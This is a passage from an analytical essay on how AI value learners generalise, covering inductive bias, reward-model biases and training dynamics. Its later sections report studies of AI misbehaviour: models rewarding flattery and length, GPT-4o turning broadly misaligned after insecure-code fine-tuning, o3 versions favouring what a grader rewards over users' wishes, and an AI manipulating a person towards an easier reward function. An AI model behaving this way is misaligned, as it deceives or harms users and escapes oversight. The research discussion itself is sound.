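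Almost nobody would follow that policy, because the count gives every possible truth the same weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. So the theorem is not evidence that learning from labels fails in practice.

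Real data also differ greatly from random draws. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. If someone labelled 1,000 cases by tossing a coin, the chance of describing the labels in 980 bits or fewer would be below 1 in 500,000. Real datasets compress far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks were still biased towards correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, and untrained networks were both strongly biased towards simple number sequences.

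Human verdicts also have structure, which is why reward models can predict choices that were not in their training data. A learner that prefers simple rules will also reject the contrived rule about annotators, which is longer than the rule it distorts. But this preference does not help much with the diary and the blog, because "avoid private material" and "avoid material you have no permission to read" are about equally simple.

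Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a rule. The Kolmogorov complexities of a thing in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages. In a language with a basic word for "grue", "green" has the longer definition. More labels normally make the constant less important, because a wrong rule makes mistakes, and including the corrections makes its description longer. This doesn't happen when two rules agree on every labelled case and differ only on a kind of case that nobody has labelled.

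Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept one lesson from the theorems, that any mechanical procedure for drawing conclusions from data has an inductive bias. The argument about similarity depends only on this lesson, so the objection to equal weights does not undermine it.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Besides using labels, an AI could learn about people's values by watching what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that even complete knowledge of behaviour would not be enough to infer those values. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The policy gives the person's action in every situation. They assume that the AI knows $\pi$ perfectly, including for situations that have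 not come up, and ask whether it can recover $R$.

Suppose a woman takes tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain this.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes | What an AI serving her reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the option with the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational (takes the option with the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
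| Indifferent (takes tea whatever the rewards) | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The same construction works for any policy. Every reward function is compatible with her behaviour if her planner is strange enough. Mistakes could also be serious. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof that, however the AI acts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right pair here, although it helps with ordinary learning problems. Any pair that reproduces her behaviour contains enough information to generate $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines of code on top of $\pi$, so these pairs are among the simplest. The rational one, for example, needs a planner that picks the highest reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does. Reversing both the planner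 and the reward function in any pair, including the correct one, also gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so simplicity cannot separate what she wants from its opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the pair people would accept as correct is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to include facts like this. But their reasons for the conjecture are weak. If a person's brain computes choices from wants by way of such biases, the correct pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. The point about reversed pairs holds without the conjecture,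 because even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would be only slightly longer, and a different programming language could make the reversal the shorter of the two.

The longer version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers other possible solutions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would allow other pairs that use one trick in some situations and a second trick in the rest.

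An appendix covers whether the AI could settle the matter by looking inside the person's head. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could read whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. However, this works only if we already know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning, and a brain has no such labels.

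Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions. These assumptions concern what people value or how rationally they act, and observed behaviour cannot establish them. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Interpreting labels also requires assumptions, because labelling is a kind of behaviour. An annotator who marks the diary case −1 might disapprove of it, or might be a contrarian who approves of it. Everyone assumes the first, and that assumption is easy to state. It is harder to specify how much of a rating reflects values and how much is error. When annotators favour longer answers, one learner may infer that people value length and another that annotators overrate it. Both inferences fit the same labels, but only the first makes length relevant to whether two answers count as similar.

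### Can the world test an extension of values?

Anyone can test the rule that all emeralds are grue by looking at a newly found emerald in 2030. Armstrong argued in 2026, in support of a research programme on value generalisation, that values cannot be corrected this way. An AI can test an empirical model against the world, and it may drop a concept such as "money" or "human" if it predicts better without it. But no observation could show that the AI had wrongly extended "harm to a human" to a simulated brain, and nobody would want it to drop "human" from its values because the concept predicted poorly.

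This contrast helps answer an objection to the planner–reward result, which is that the same trick works on physics, yet nobody concludes that physics is impossible. One can put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add a law that does nothing. This contrived division and the usual one predict that history equally well. But an AI that serves people's values can't treat such divisions as interchangeable, because it acts on the reward function and treats the planner as a source of error.

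Some values can be tested, though. Under de Font-Reaulx's definition of a value, a value learner predicts how a person would judge an outcome when they encounter it, and experience can confirm or refute the prediction. This works well for songs but is useless for catastrophes that nobody should try out. People's judgements also often depend on how they are asked. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

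The AI may also be able to influence the result. In another appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that is almost sure what a person's reward function is but gives a small probability to another that is very easy to satisfy. The AI may expect to do better by changing the person's behaviour to fit the easier function.

One could rule this out by requiring the person to be well informed and free from pressure. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong treats "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" as meaningful, though nobody can define it formally. Working out what comes closest to such feedback in a strange situation is then itself a problem of extending values. People can therefore test an extension by asking someone, but they have to make a normative assumption about the conditions under which the answer counts.

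There might also be objectively correct ways to extend values that a sufficiently good reasoner could find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith leaves this open in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, but thinks it plausible that at least part of the method is specific to humans. People may care about extending their concepts in a particular way because it is theirs, even if they cannot describe it. An objective answer would still not be contained in the labels, though it would not depend on a designer either.

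De Font-Reaulx offers a more practical way to reduce the problem. Many values are instrumental, so facts about cause and effect settle how to extend them. His example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. If she attaches no value to vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = \big[P(\text{flu} \mid \text{not vaccinated}) - P(\text{flu} \mid \text{vaccinated})\big] \times \big[V(\text{no flu}) - V(\text{flu})\big]$$

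where the probabilities are her own. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and having the flu is 50 points worse for her than not having it, vaccination is worth 3 points. An AI can infer that she would value a nasal spray with the same effect equally, though it looks nothing like an injection, and that she would see no point in an injection of salt water. The similarity metric here comes from causal knowledge, with two outcomes counting as alike if they have the same effects on what she values more fundamentally.

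This answers much of the argument, because it lets an AI extend many values without new labels or a designer's list of features, but it does not extend the fundamental values. Someone who values health may or may not count a body with mostly artificial organs as healthy, and knowing how the organs work does not settle the question.

### Fitting the metric to the labels

The third premise also needs a qualification. Labels cannot distinguish between rules that all fit them, but they can provide evidence for one metric over another, because we can test how well each metric predicts each label from the others. With only the diary and the blog, every metric scored the same on this test. Suppose the AI assistant from that example now has four labels.

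| Act | Private | Friend has agreed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the diary unasked | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reading the blog | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Reading a private letter the friend has handed over | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Reading a public post the friend has asked it to leave alone | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The total squared error is now about 10.3 with the privacy weights used earlier (1.45 on privacy and 0.01 on consent) and about 1.8 with the consent weights (0.05 on privacy and 2.59 on consent). A computer searching for the weights with the lowest error would raise the consent weight and push the privacy weight towards zero, without anyone having to specify that consent matters.

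Statisticians have a standard method of this kind, automatic relevance determination, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed for neural networks in the 1990s. In a Gaussian process, it gives each feature its own weight in the kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\Big)$$

The method chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, averaging over all the functions the kernel allows. Features that do not help predict the labels end up with weights close to zero, so they have almost no effect on how the learner compares cases.

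Searching through many metrics costs surprisingly little. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among learning algorithms by cross-validation causes little overfitting, even with a large number of candidates. A standard bound, which they quote in a more general form, shows why. If a learner picks the best of $M$ candidates using $n$ held-out labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true error rate exceeds its measured one by at most

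$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 labels and a 95% guarantee, the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 metrics and 2.9 for a million. But the guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the held-out cases, and generalising values is hardest when new cases come from a different source.

Labelled cases may not be enough to determine the weights. Suppose the table had a third feature, whether the friend understood what was being agreed to. In all four acts, it would have the same value as agreement. The distances between the acts would then depend only on the sum of the two weights, so every way of dividing 2.59 between agreement and understanding would give the same error of 1.8. But the division matters in a new case where the friend taps "agree" without reading the request and the material is private. The similarity-weighted average predicts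 +0.64 if agreement has all of the weight and −0.64 if understanding has it. Even the sign of the prediction therefore depends on some default in the method rather than on the labels. If a feature never varies among the labelled cases, the labels don't constrain its weight at all.

One more label would settle this case, so a learner could ask about cases on which its candidate rules disagree. This is efficient when there are few candidates. If each yes-or-no question eliminates half of the remaining rules, ten questions are enough to choose among 1,024. But without any restriction there are $2^{1000}$ possible rules for 1,000 cases, and the learner has to ask about every case. It also needs "understood" among its features to identify the question that would settle this case.

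### Learning what matters from other domains

Labels from one domain may leave some weights undetermined, but labels from other domains can determine them. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) studied this idea using Goodman's term "overhypothesis", meaning a generalisation about what other generalisations are like. In Goodman's example, someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains marbles of a single colour. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can be fairly confident that the rest are black.

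Kemp and colleagues model this with two levels. Each bag has its own proportion of black marbles, and a higher-level number $\alpha$ says how mixed the bags tend to be. If $\beta$ is the average proportion of black marbles over all bags, then after one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this is 95% if $\alpha = 0.1$ (bags of one colour) and 55% if $\alpha = 10$ (mixed bags). The model learns $\alpha$ from the earlier bags, so nobody has to decide in advance how much weight to give one marble.

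A learner can use the same mathematics to learn which features to generalise by. English-speaking children tend to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape more often than to objects of the same colour. Kemp and colleagues showed that a learner can pick up this preference from a small number of familiar categories, by noticing that their members share a shape but vary in colour. Their model could also learn that different kinds of category follow different patterns, with shape mattering for solid objects and material for substances.

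A value learner could use this method to find out when consent matters. If verdicts on medical procedures, borrowed property and private letters all depend on consent and hardly at all on the setting, the learner might need only one verdict about a new technology to extend the pattern to it. If it also finds that consent makes no difference to acts such as looking in shop windows, it can let the weight on consent depend on the type of act. This would answer the objection that no single weight suits both medical procedures and looking in shop windows.

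This is the most serious challenge to the idea that a designer must specify the metric, since the part that looked most like a value judgement now comes from data. But the inference depends on the new domain being like the old ones. The single black marble is informative if the new bag came from the same factory as the earlier bags, but those bags are misleading if the new one came from a shop that sells mixed bags. Likewise, a learner has to judge that brain scans are the same type of domain as medicine and property before applying what it learned from those domains, and that is already a judgement of similarity.

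### Where the regress stops

A learner could also learn the similarity between domains from a collection of groups of domains, and then repeat this at higher levels. At each level, it needs data from a wider range of cases and still relies on some assumption that didn't come from those data. In the marble model, the assumptions at the top level are a fixed distribution over possible values of $\alpha$ and the choice to describe marbles by colour and group them by bag.

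Past success cannot replace this last assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) restates the old objection that it is circular to trust induction because it has worked before, since that is itself an induction. Learning theory offers a weaker kind of support. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes a model-relative justification, which shows that a method does well if the model suits the problem, from an absolute justification of the model itself, which does not exist. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods were never claimed to have an absolute justification, because the user has to supply both the data and a model that expresses a bias.

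But the bias can come from a network's architecture, from pretraining on other data, or from people who say directly which cases seem alike to them, so the user doesn't have to write it down by hand. In humans, tendencies inherited or acquired early in life stop the regress without a designer. The top-level assumptions also matter less when there are many domains to learn from. After dozens of bags, two people who started with different opinions about $\alpha$ will make nearly the same predictions about the next bag from the same factory.

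*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any encoding of values, however sophisticated at first, will fail to fit the new situations that advanced AI systems create. If so, a designer's written list of features and weights would become outdated, which counts against having a designer write the metric. But a metric learned from labels and then never updated would become outdated too, so the argument supports continuing to revise the metric more than it supports learning it.

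Revision also needs a starting point. When a new kind of case appears, someone or something has to notice that the old features no longer describe it properly. In the example of the friend who tapped "agree", a learner that records only agreement classifies the case as another permitted act, and nothing prompts it to ask.

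## The inductive biases of today's value learners

A reward model built on a large language model has a similarity metric even though nobody chose it, because training the model on one case also changes its scores for others. A short calculation shows how much each score changes.

### What one training step does to other cases

A network computes the score $f(x)$ of a case $x$ using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the score would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, handles one labelled case as follows.

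1. It subtracts the network's score from the label. If the label is 1 and the score is 0.2, the error $e$ is 0.8.
2. It changes each parameter in proportion to the error and to that parameter's effect on the score of $x$. The whole change is $\eta\, e\, \nabla f(x)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.01.
3. The score of any other case $x'$ depends on the same parameters, so it changes too, by approximately

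$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\, e\, K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to explain how networks generalise. Two cases are alike under this kernel if a training step on one changes the score of the other. If $K$ is 5, the step above raises the score of $x'$ by 0.04. If $K$ is zero, the score does not change, and if $K$ is negative, it falls. The network's structure and current parameter values determine $K$, so nobody has to choose it.

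Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly describes one training example's influence on another as a combination of how similar the two are and how strong the update is. Language models need a longer formula because they give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies that formula to over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests, and simplifies it by considering only the first token of each answer. Training a model to refuse a dangerous request will also make it refuse a harmless one if the two have similar gradients, even if no person would confuse them.

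The kernel also affects which patterns a network learns first. For very wide networks trained on squared error, Jacot and colleagues show that the error splits into independent patterns across the training cases, each of which shrinks with training time $t$ as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is higher for patterns that are more prominent under the kernel. By the time a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ has lost 10% of its error, one with $\lambda = 10$ has lost 65%. Developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, which makes the learner rely more on the prominent patterns, whether or not people care about them.

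### When the kernel changes

The calculation is accurate for one small step, but the kernel changes as the parameters change over a whole training run. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant if the network's layers are infinitely wide. Training then amounts to prediction with a fixed similarity metric, which depends only on the network's depth, the function each unit computes and the spread of the initial parameters.

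Real networks have finite layers, and several authors think the fixed kernel misses what matters most about them. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that, with a frozen kernel, what happens inside the network during training has no effect on how it learns. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly cites work in which the scale of the initial parameters determines whether a network keeps its original kernel or learns new features. According to *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), realistic models usually fall outside the conditions for a fixed kernel. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly disagrees, arguing that one can define features that evolve during training even under those conditions.

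If the kernel changes during training, the labels help shape the metric, as they did when a computer fitted the weights on privacy and consent. But the metric at the start is then a poor guide to the metric at the end. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that the influence of one example on another can change sign during training. For example, a label on the diary could at first lower the score of the private messages and later raise it.

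A fixed kernel should describe fine-tuning (training an already capable model a little further) better, because the parameters need to move less. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 examples per label. A kernel computed before fine-tuning did about as well as fine-tuning itself on 12 tasks. On 8 of the 14, direct measurements also showed the network behaving much as a fixed kernel predicts, judged by thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand.

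The kernel did worst when the prompt gave the model little idea of the task. When the task was to sort questions by type and the prompt was just a colon, the kernel reached 56% accuracy with 16 examples per label, against 80% for fine-tuning. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 when the researchers put a new output layer on the model. Reward models usually have a new output layer and learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so they are probably further from a fixed kernel than most of these classifiers were.

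### One set of labels, four verdicts

A small example can separate some of the sources of a learner's bias. In the four labelled acts from the diary example, the friend's agreement and understanding always went together, so the labels could not show which mattered. Suppose a learner scores each act by a weighted sum of three features (private, agreed and understood), each coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. It trains on all four acts at every step until it fits the labels. The new case is the private one in which the friend taps "agree" without reading the request.

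| Set-up | Final weight on agreement | Final weight on understanding | Score of the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, all weights starting at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, but with agreement recorded as +2 or −2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement recorded as +2 or −2, and an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Gradient descent, with the weight on understanding starting at 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

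All four learners fit the labels perfectly, and none of them gives privacy any weight. They disagree about the new case because of choices that look purely technical. In the second row, agreement is encoded with larger numbers, so each training step changes its weight more. A network's architecture has a similar effect when it encodes some features of a case more prominently than others.

The third row changes the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which Malladi and colleagues show acts early in training roughly like an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients. Its kernel is $\nabla f(x') \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x))$. This kernel is asymmetric, like the judgements about countries that Tversky collected, so training on $x$ can move the score of $x'$ more than training on $x'$ moves the score of $x$. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, Adam and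 ordinary gradient descent finished within 4 percentage points of each other when the model had a prompt. However, the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. In the table, the second and third learners also agree on every labelled act and differ only on the new one.

The weights in the last row start from values that earlier training might have produced. These starting values already gave most of the fit, so training on the labels changed little.

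The form of the feedback adds another source of bias. Reward models learn from comparisons, and for the Bradley–Terry formula the training step works out as

$$\Delta r(x) \approx \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big[K(x, c) - K(x, d)\big]$$

where $c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $d$ is the one they rejected and $P$ is the probability that the model already gave to that choice. The score of an unjudged answer $x$ rises if $x$ is more similar to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out. But if the chosen answer is more accurate, longer and more polite, the step credits all three differences, in proportions that depend on the kernel.

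Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe this as compressing a judgement with many dimensions into a single signal. They gave reward models four extra measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ten models scored below 0.74 without the measurements, and the best reached 0.84 with them. Some of this gain may reflect habits that the annotators would not defend, such as judging answers by their length.

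Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that when the compared answers were not generated by the model being trained, running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. Ren attributes this to the side effects that pushing down one answer has on others. Training on a correct label can therefore make the model less likely to give the desired answer in the very case the label describes.

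### Reward models and the language models they start from

Developers normally turn a finished language model into a reward model instead of training one from scratch, so the effect of starting weights is easy to find in practice. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of language models. They gave each model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing, and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They used word lists from psychology to identify answers that concern agency, such as success and skill, and answers that concern communion, such as love and friendship.

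Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern was reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Even when one developer trained a model from each family on the same comparisons, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

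Christian and colleagues then found the same difference before any preference training, in the probabilities that small pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to agency and communion words. They also compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model they tested with every such Gemma 2 model, 21 pairs in all. In each pair, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

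More preference data reduced the difference but did not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. In the run they followed most closely, the gap narrowed early and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the difference between the two families took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another developer's pair of models showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its biases too.

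A likely explanation is that comparisons of chatbot answers seldom bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Training on these comparisons would then leave the scores of these words close to where the base model put them, as in the last row of the table. The reward model would judge such questions using similarities learned mostly from how words occur together in the pretraining text. But Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and in how they divide text into tokens, so the experiments show that the base model matters without isolating the effect of its pretraining text. The experiments also don't compare the models with people, so they don't show which family is closer to human values.

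A developer's choice of base model is partly a choice of similarity metric. Two reward models can agree on nearly all the comparisons in a test set and still rank answers to an unusual question differently.

### Features that reward models overrate

Other biases concern the style of an answer more than its values. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, adding more of the feature and leaving the rest alone. They then reversed the change with a second rewrite, so that both answers being compared had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs.

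On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The average covers large differences between features. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but in a separate test, three general language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer around 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

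Part of the bias probably comes from the labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The answers with jargon may often have shown expertise too, which would be a good reason to choose them. The reward models seem to have treated any answer full of technical terms as similar to the expert ones, even after the rewriting had separated the terms from the expertise.

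Other explanations are possible. The rewriting may have changed more than the intended feature, although the second rewrite was meant to reduce this. Human votes were also noisy, and where people split almost evenly, as they did on flattery, even a good model will often disagree with the majority. Neither point easily explains why models and people leaned in opposite directions overall.

Imbalanced labels may not fully explain why reward models favour long answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 80,000 comparisons in which the chosen answers were shorter on average, at 623 tokens including the prompt against 707 for the rejected ones. The model's scores on a separate benchmark still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. Li and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry training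 objective, but their evidence doesn't rule out other causes. The base model may already have favoured long answers. A few very long rejected answers could also have raised the average even if annotators usually chose the longer answer in each pair. And some of the correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a reward model can learn a spurious feature from few labels. They took 71,600 comparisons and added pairs of answers with the same wording, one plain and one in bold or formatted as a list, and marked the formatted one as better. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. The reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Without the formatted examples, these rates fell to 49.0% and 52.5%.

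The formula for comparisons may explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so every other feature cancelled and the whole training step went towards formatting. In an ordinary pair, the step is spread across many differences. The same mechanism could help teach a feature that people do care about. For example, a developer could write pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone has consented, and a small number of them might give consent a large weight.

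### What it costs to remove a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this approach to remove biases. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models to keep scoring the other answer higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general benchmark hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so training them against it overcorrected.

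Li and colleagues changed the training objective instead. During training, a small second network is trained to predict from the encodings of two answers which one is longer. The reward model has to fit the annotators' choices while making that prediction as difficult as possible, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second goal. The method makes the encodings of long and short answers more similar, so that length can no longer separate them.

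At $\lambda = 1$, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.533 to 0.468, so length still accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. Language models trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens against 754 for the original model, and did better on a range of tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training the reward model took 67 minutes instead of 50.

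A stronger correction had a larger downside. With $\lambda = 10$, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hardest part of a benchmark but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easiest part. Li and colleagues think that simple cues such as length are often good enough for easy cases. On a second benchmark, the same setting significantly reduced accuracy, and they recommend $\lambda = 1$.

Correcting a reward model for two biases at once made each correction weaker. Li and colleagues added a flattering phrase to 40% of the answers in another dataset, more often to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. An ordinary reward model picked the better answer 82.6% of the time when the worse one began with the phrase. Correcting for flattery alone raised this to 88.6%, but correcting for both flattery and length raised it only to 84.4%. The combined correction still did better than no correction on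 both biases, and it had the best overall accuracy on one benchmark.

Both methods require a designer to first name the few features that the network should ignore, and they leave the rest of the metric to the network. This takes much less work than writing the whole metric, but it cannot remove a bias that nobody has noticed. It also treats the named features as irrelevant everywhere, although a user who asks for a detailed explanation may rightly want a longer answer.

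### How narrow training spreads

Reward models only score behaviour, so experiments that train a language model on one kind of behaviour and then test it on another give more direct evidence about what the model treats as similar. These experiments can reveal similarities that nobody would have thought to correct.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned in this way, compared with almost none of the original model's.

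The rules "write insecure code" and "act against the user" fit the training examples equally well, and the model partly followed the broader one. It seems to have treated sabotaging code as similar to other ways of harming people. A control experiment supports this. When the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class, the same code did not make the model misaligned elsewhere. The relevant feature was therefore something about the code's purpose rather than the code itself.

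The model could behave like this without a general concept of harm. In its pretraining text, people who secretly sabotage code may also tend to say malicious things. Fine-tuning could then have made the model imitate that kind of author, so that two acts count as similar if the same person would do both. Superficial similarity also played a part. Betley and colleagues trained another model to continue number sequences with numbers that have sinister associations, and it gave misaligned answers mainly when a question's format resembled that of the training examples. Tests of behaviour alone cannot settle whether models have a single internal direction for "good".

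The spread of a behaviour can be useful if the behaviour is good. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well in difficult situations. Training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice looks quite unlike acting in such a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

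Direct training seems to have taught the model to treat cases as similar when they share the test's set-up. The advice covered different situations, but the reasons in it would also apply to the model's own choices. If the model learned those reasons, its similarity metric was closer to one that groups the approved blood draw with the borrowed car, which share almost nothing except consent.

But the kinds of training differ in more than the reasons they give. Advice on many dilemmas may be more varied than cases modelled on one test, and varied examples share fewer accidental features for a model to learn. Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI might also work by changing which character the model imitates, the reverse of what may have happened with the insecure code. Comparing training on answers with and without reasons, while keeping the situations and the amount of text fixed,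 would help to separate these explanations.

Reinforcement learning can favour a less welcome similarity. A grader scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

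The later versions seem to have treated cases as alike when the same behaviour would score highly, rather than when it would serve the same human purpose. Greater capability is another possible explanation, but it does not by itself predict whether they would favour the grader or users, since more capable versions would presumably be better at applying what they had learned about both. They may have found it easier to use their new beliefs about the grader because grading was a larger part of their recent training. With only one run of one model, it is hard to tell how general the trend is.

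In ordinary training, the grader and the users mostly want the same things, just as agreement and understanding coincided in the four labelled acts. Where they differ, the model is scored on what the grader wants, so more training with the same grader does not push the model towards what the users want.

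## Similarity specified by a designer

A developer can specify part of the similarity metric instead of letting it depend on starting weights and optimisers. Designers have done this by listing the features that matter, setting how far apart two people are, training a network on invented tasks, and describing how one value depends on another.

### Hand-chosen features

In classical inverse reinforcement learning, a designer chooses features $\phi_j$ of a situation, and the learner assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(x)$. The learner infers the weights $w_j$ from what the person does. One standard method looks for behaviour with the same average total of each feature as the person's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, behaviour that matches those totals earns as much reward as the person's own, whatever the weights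 are.

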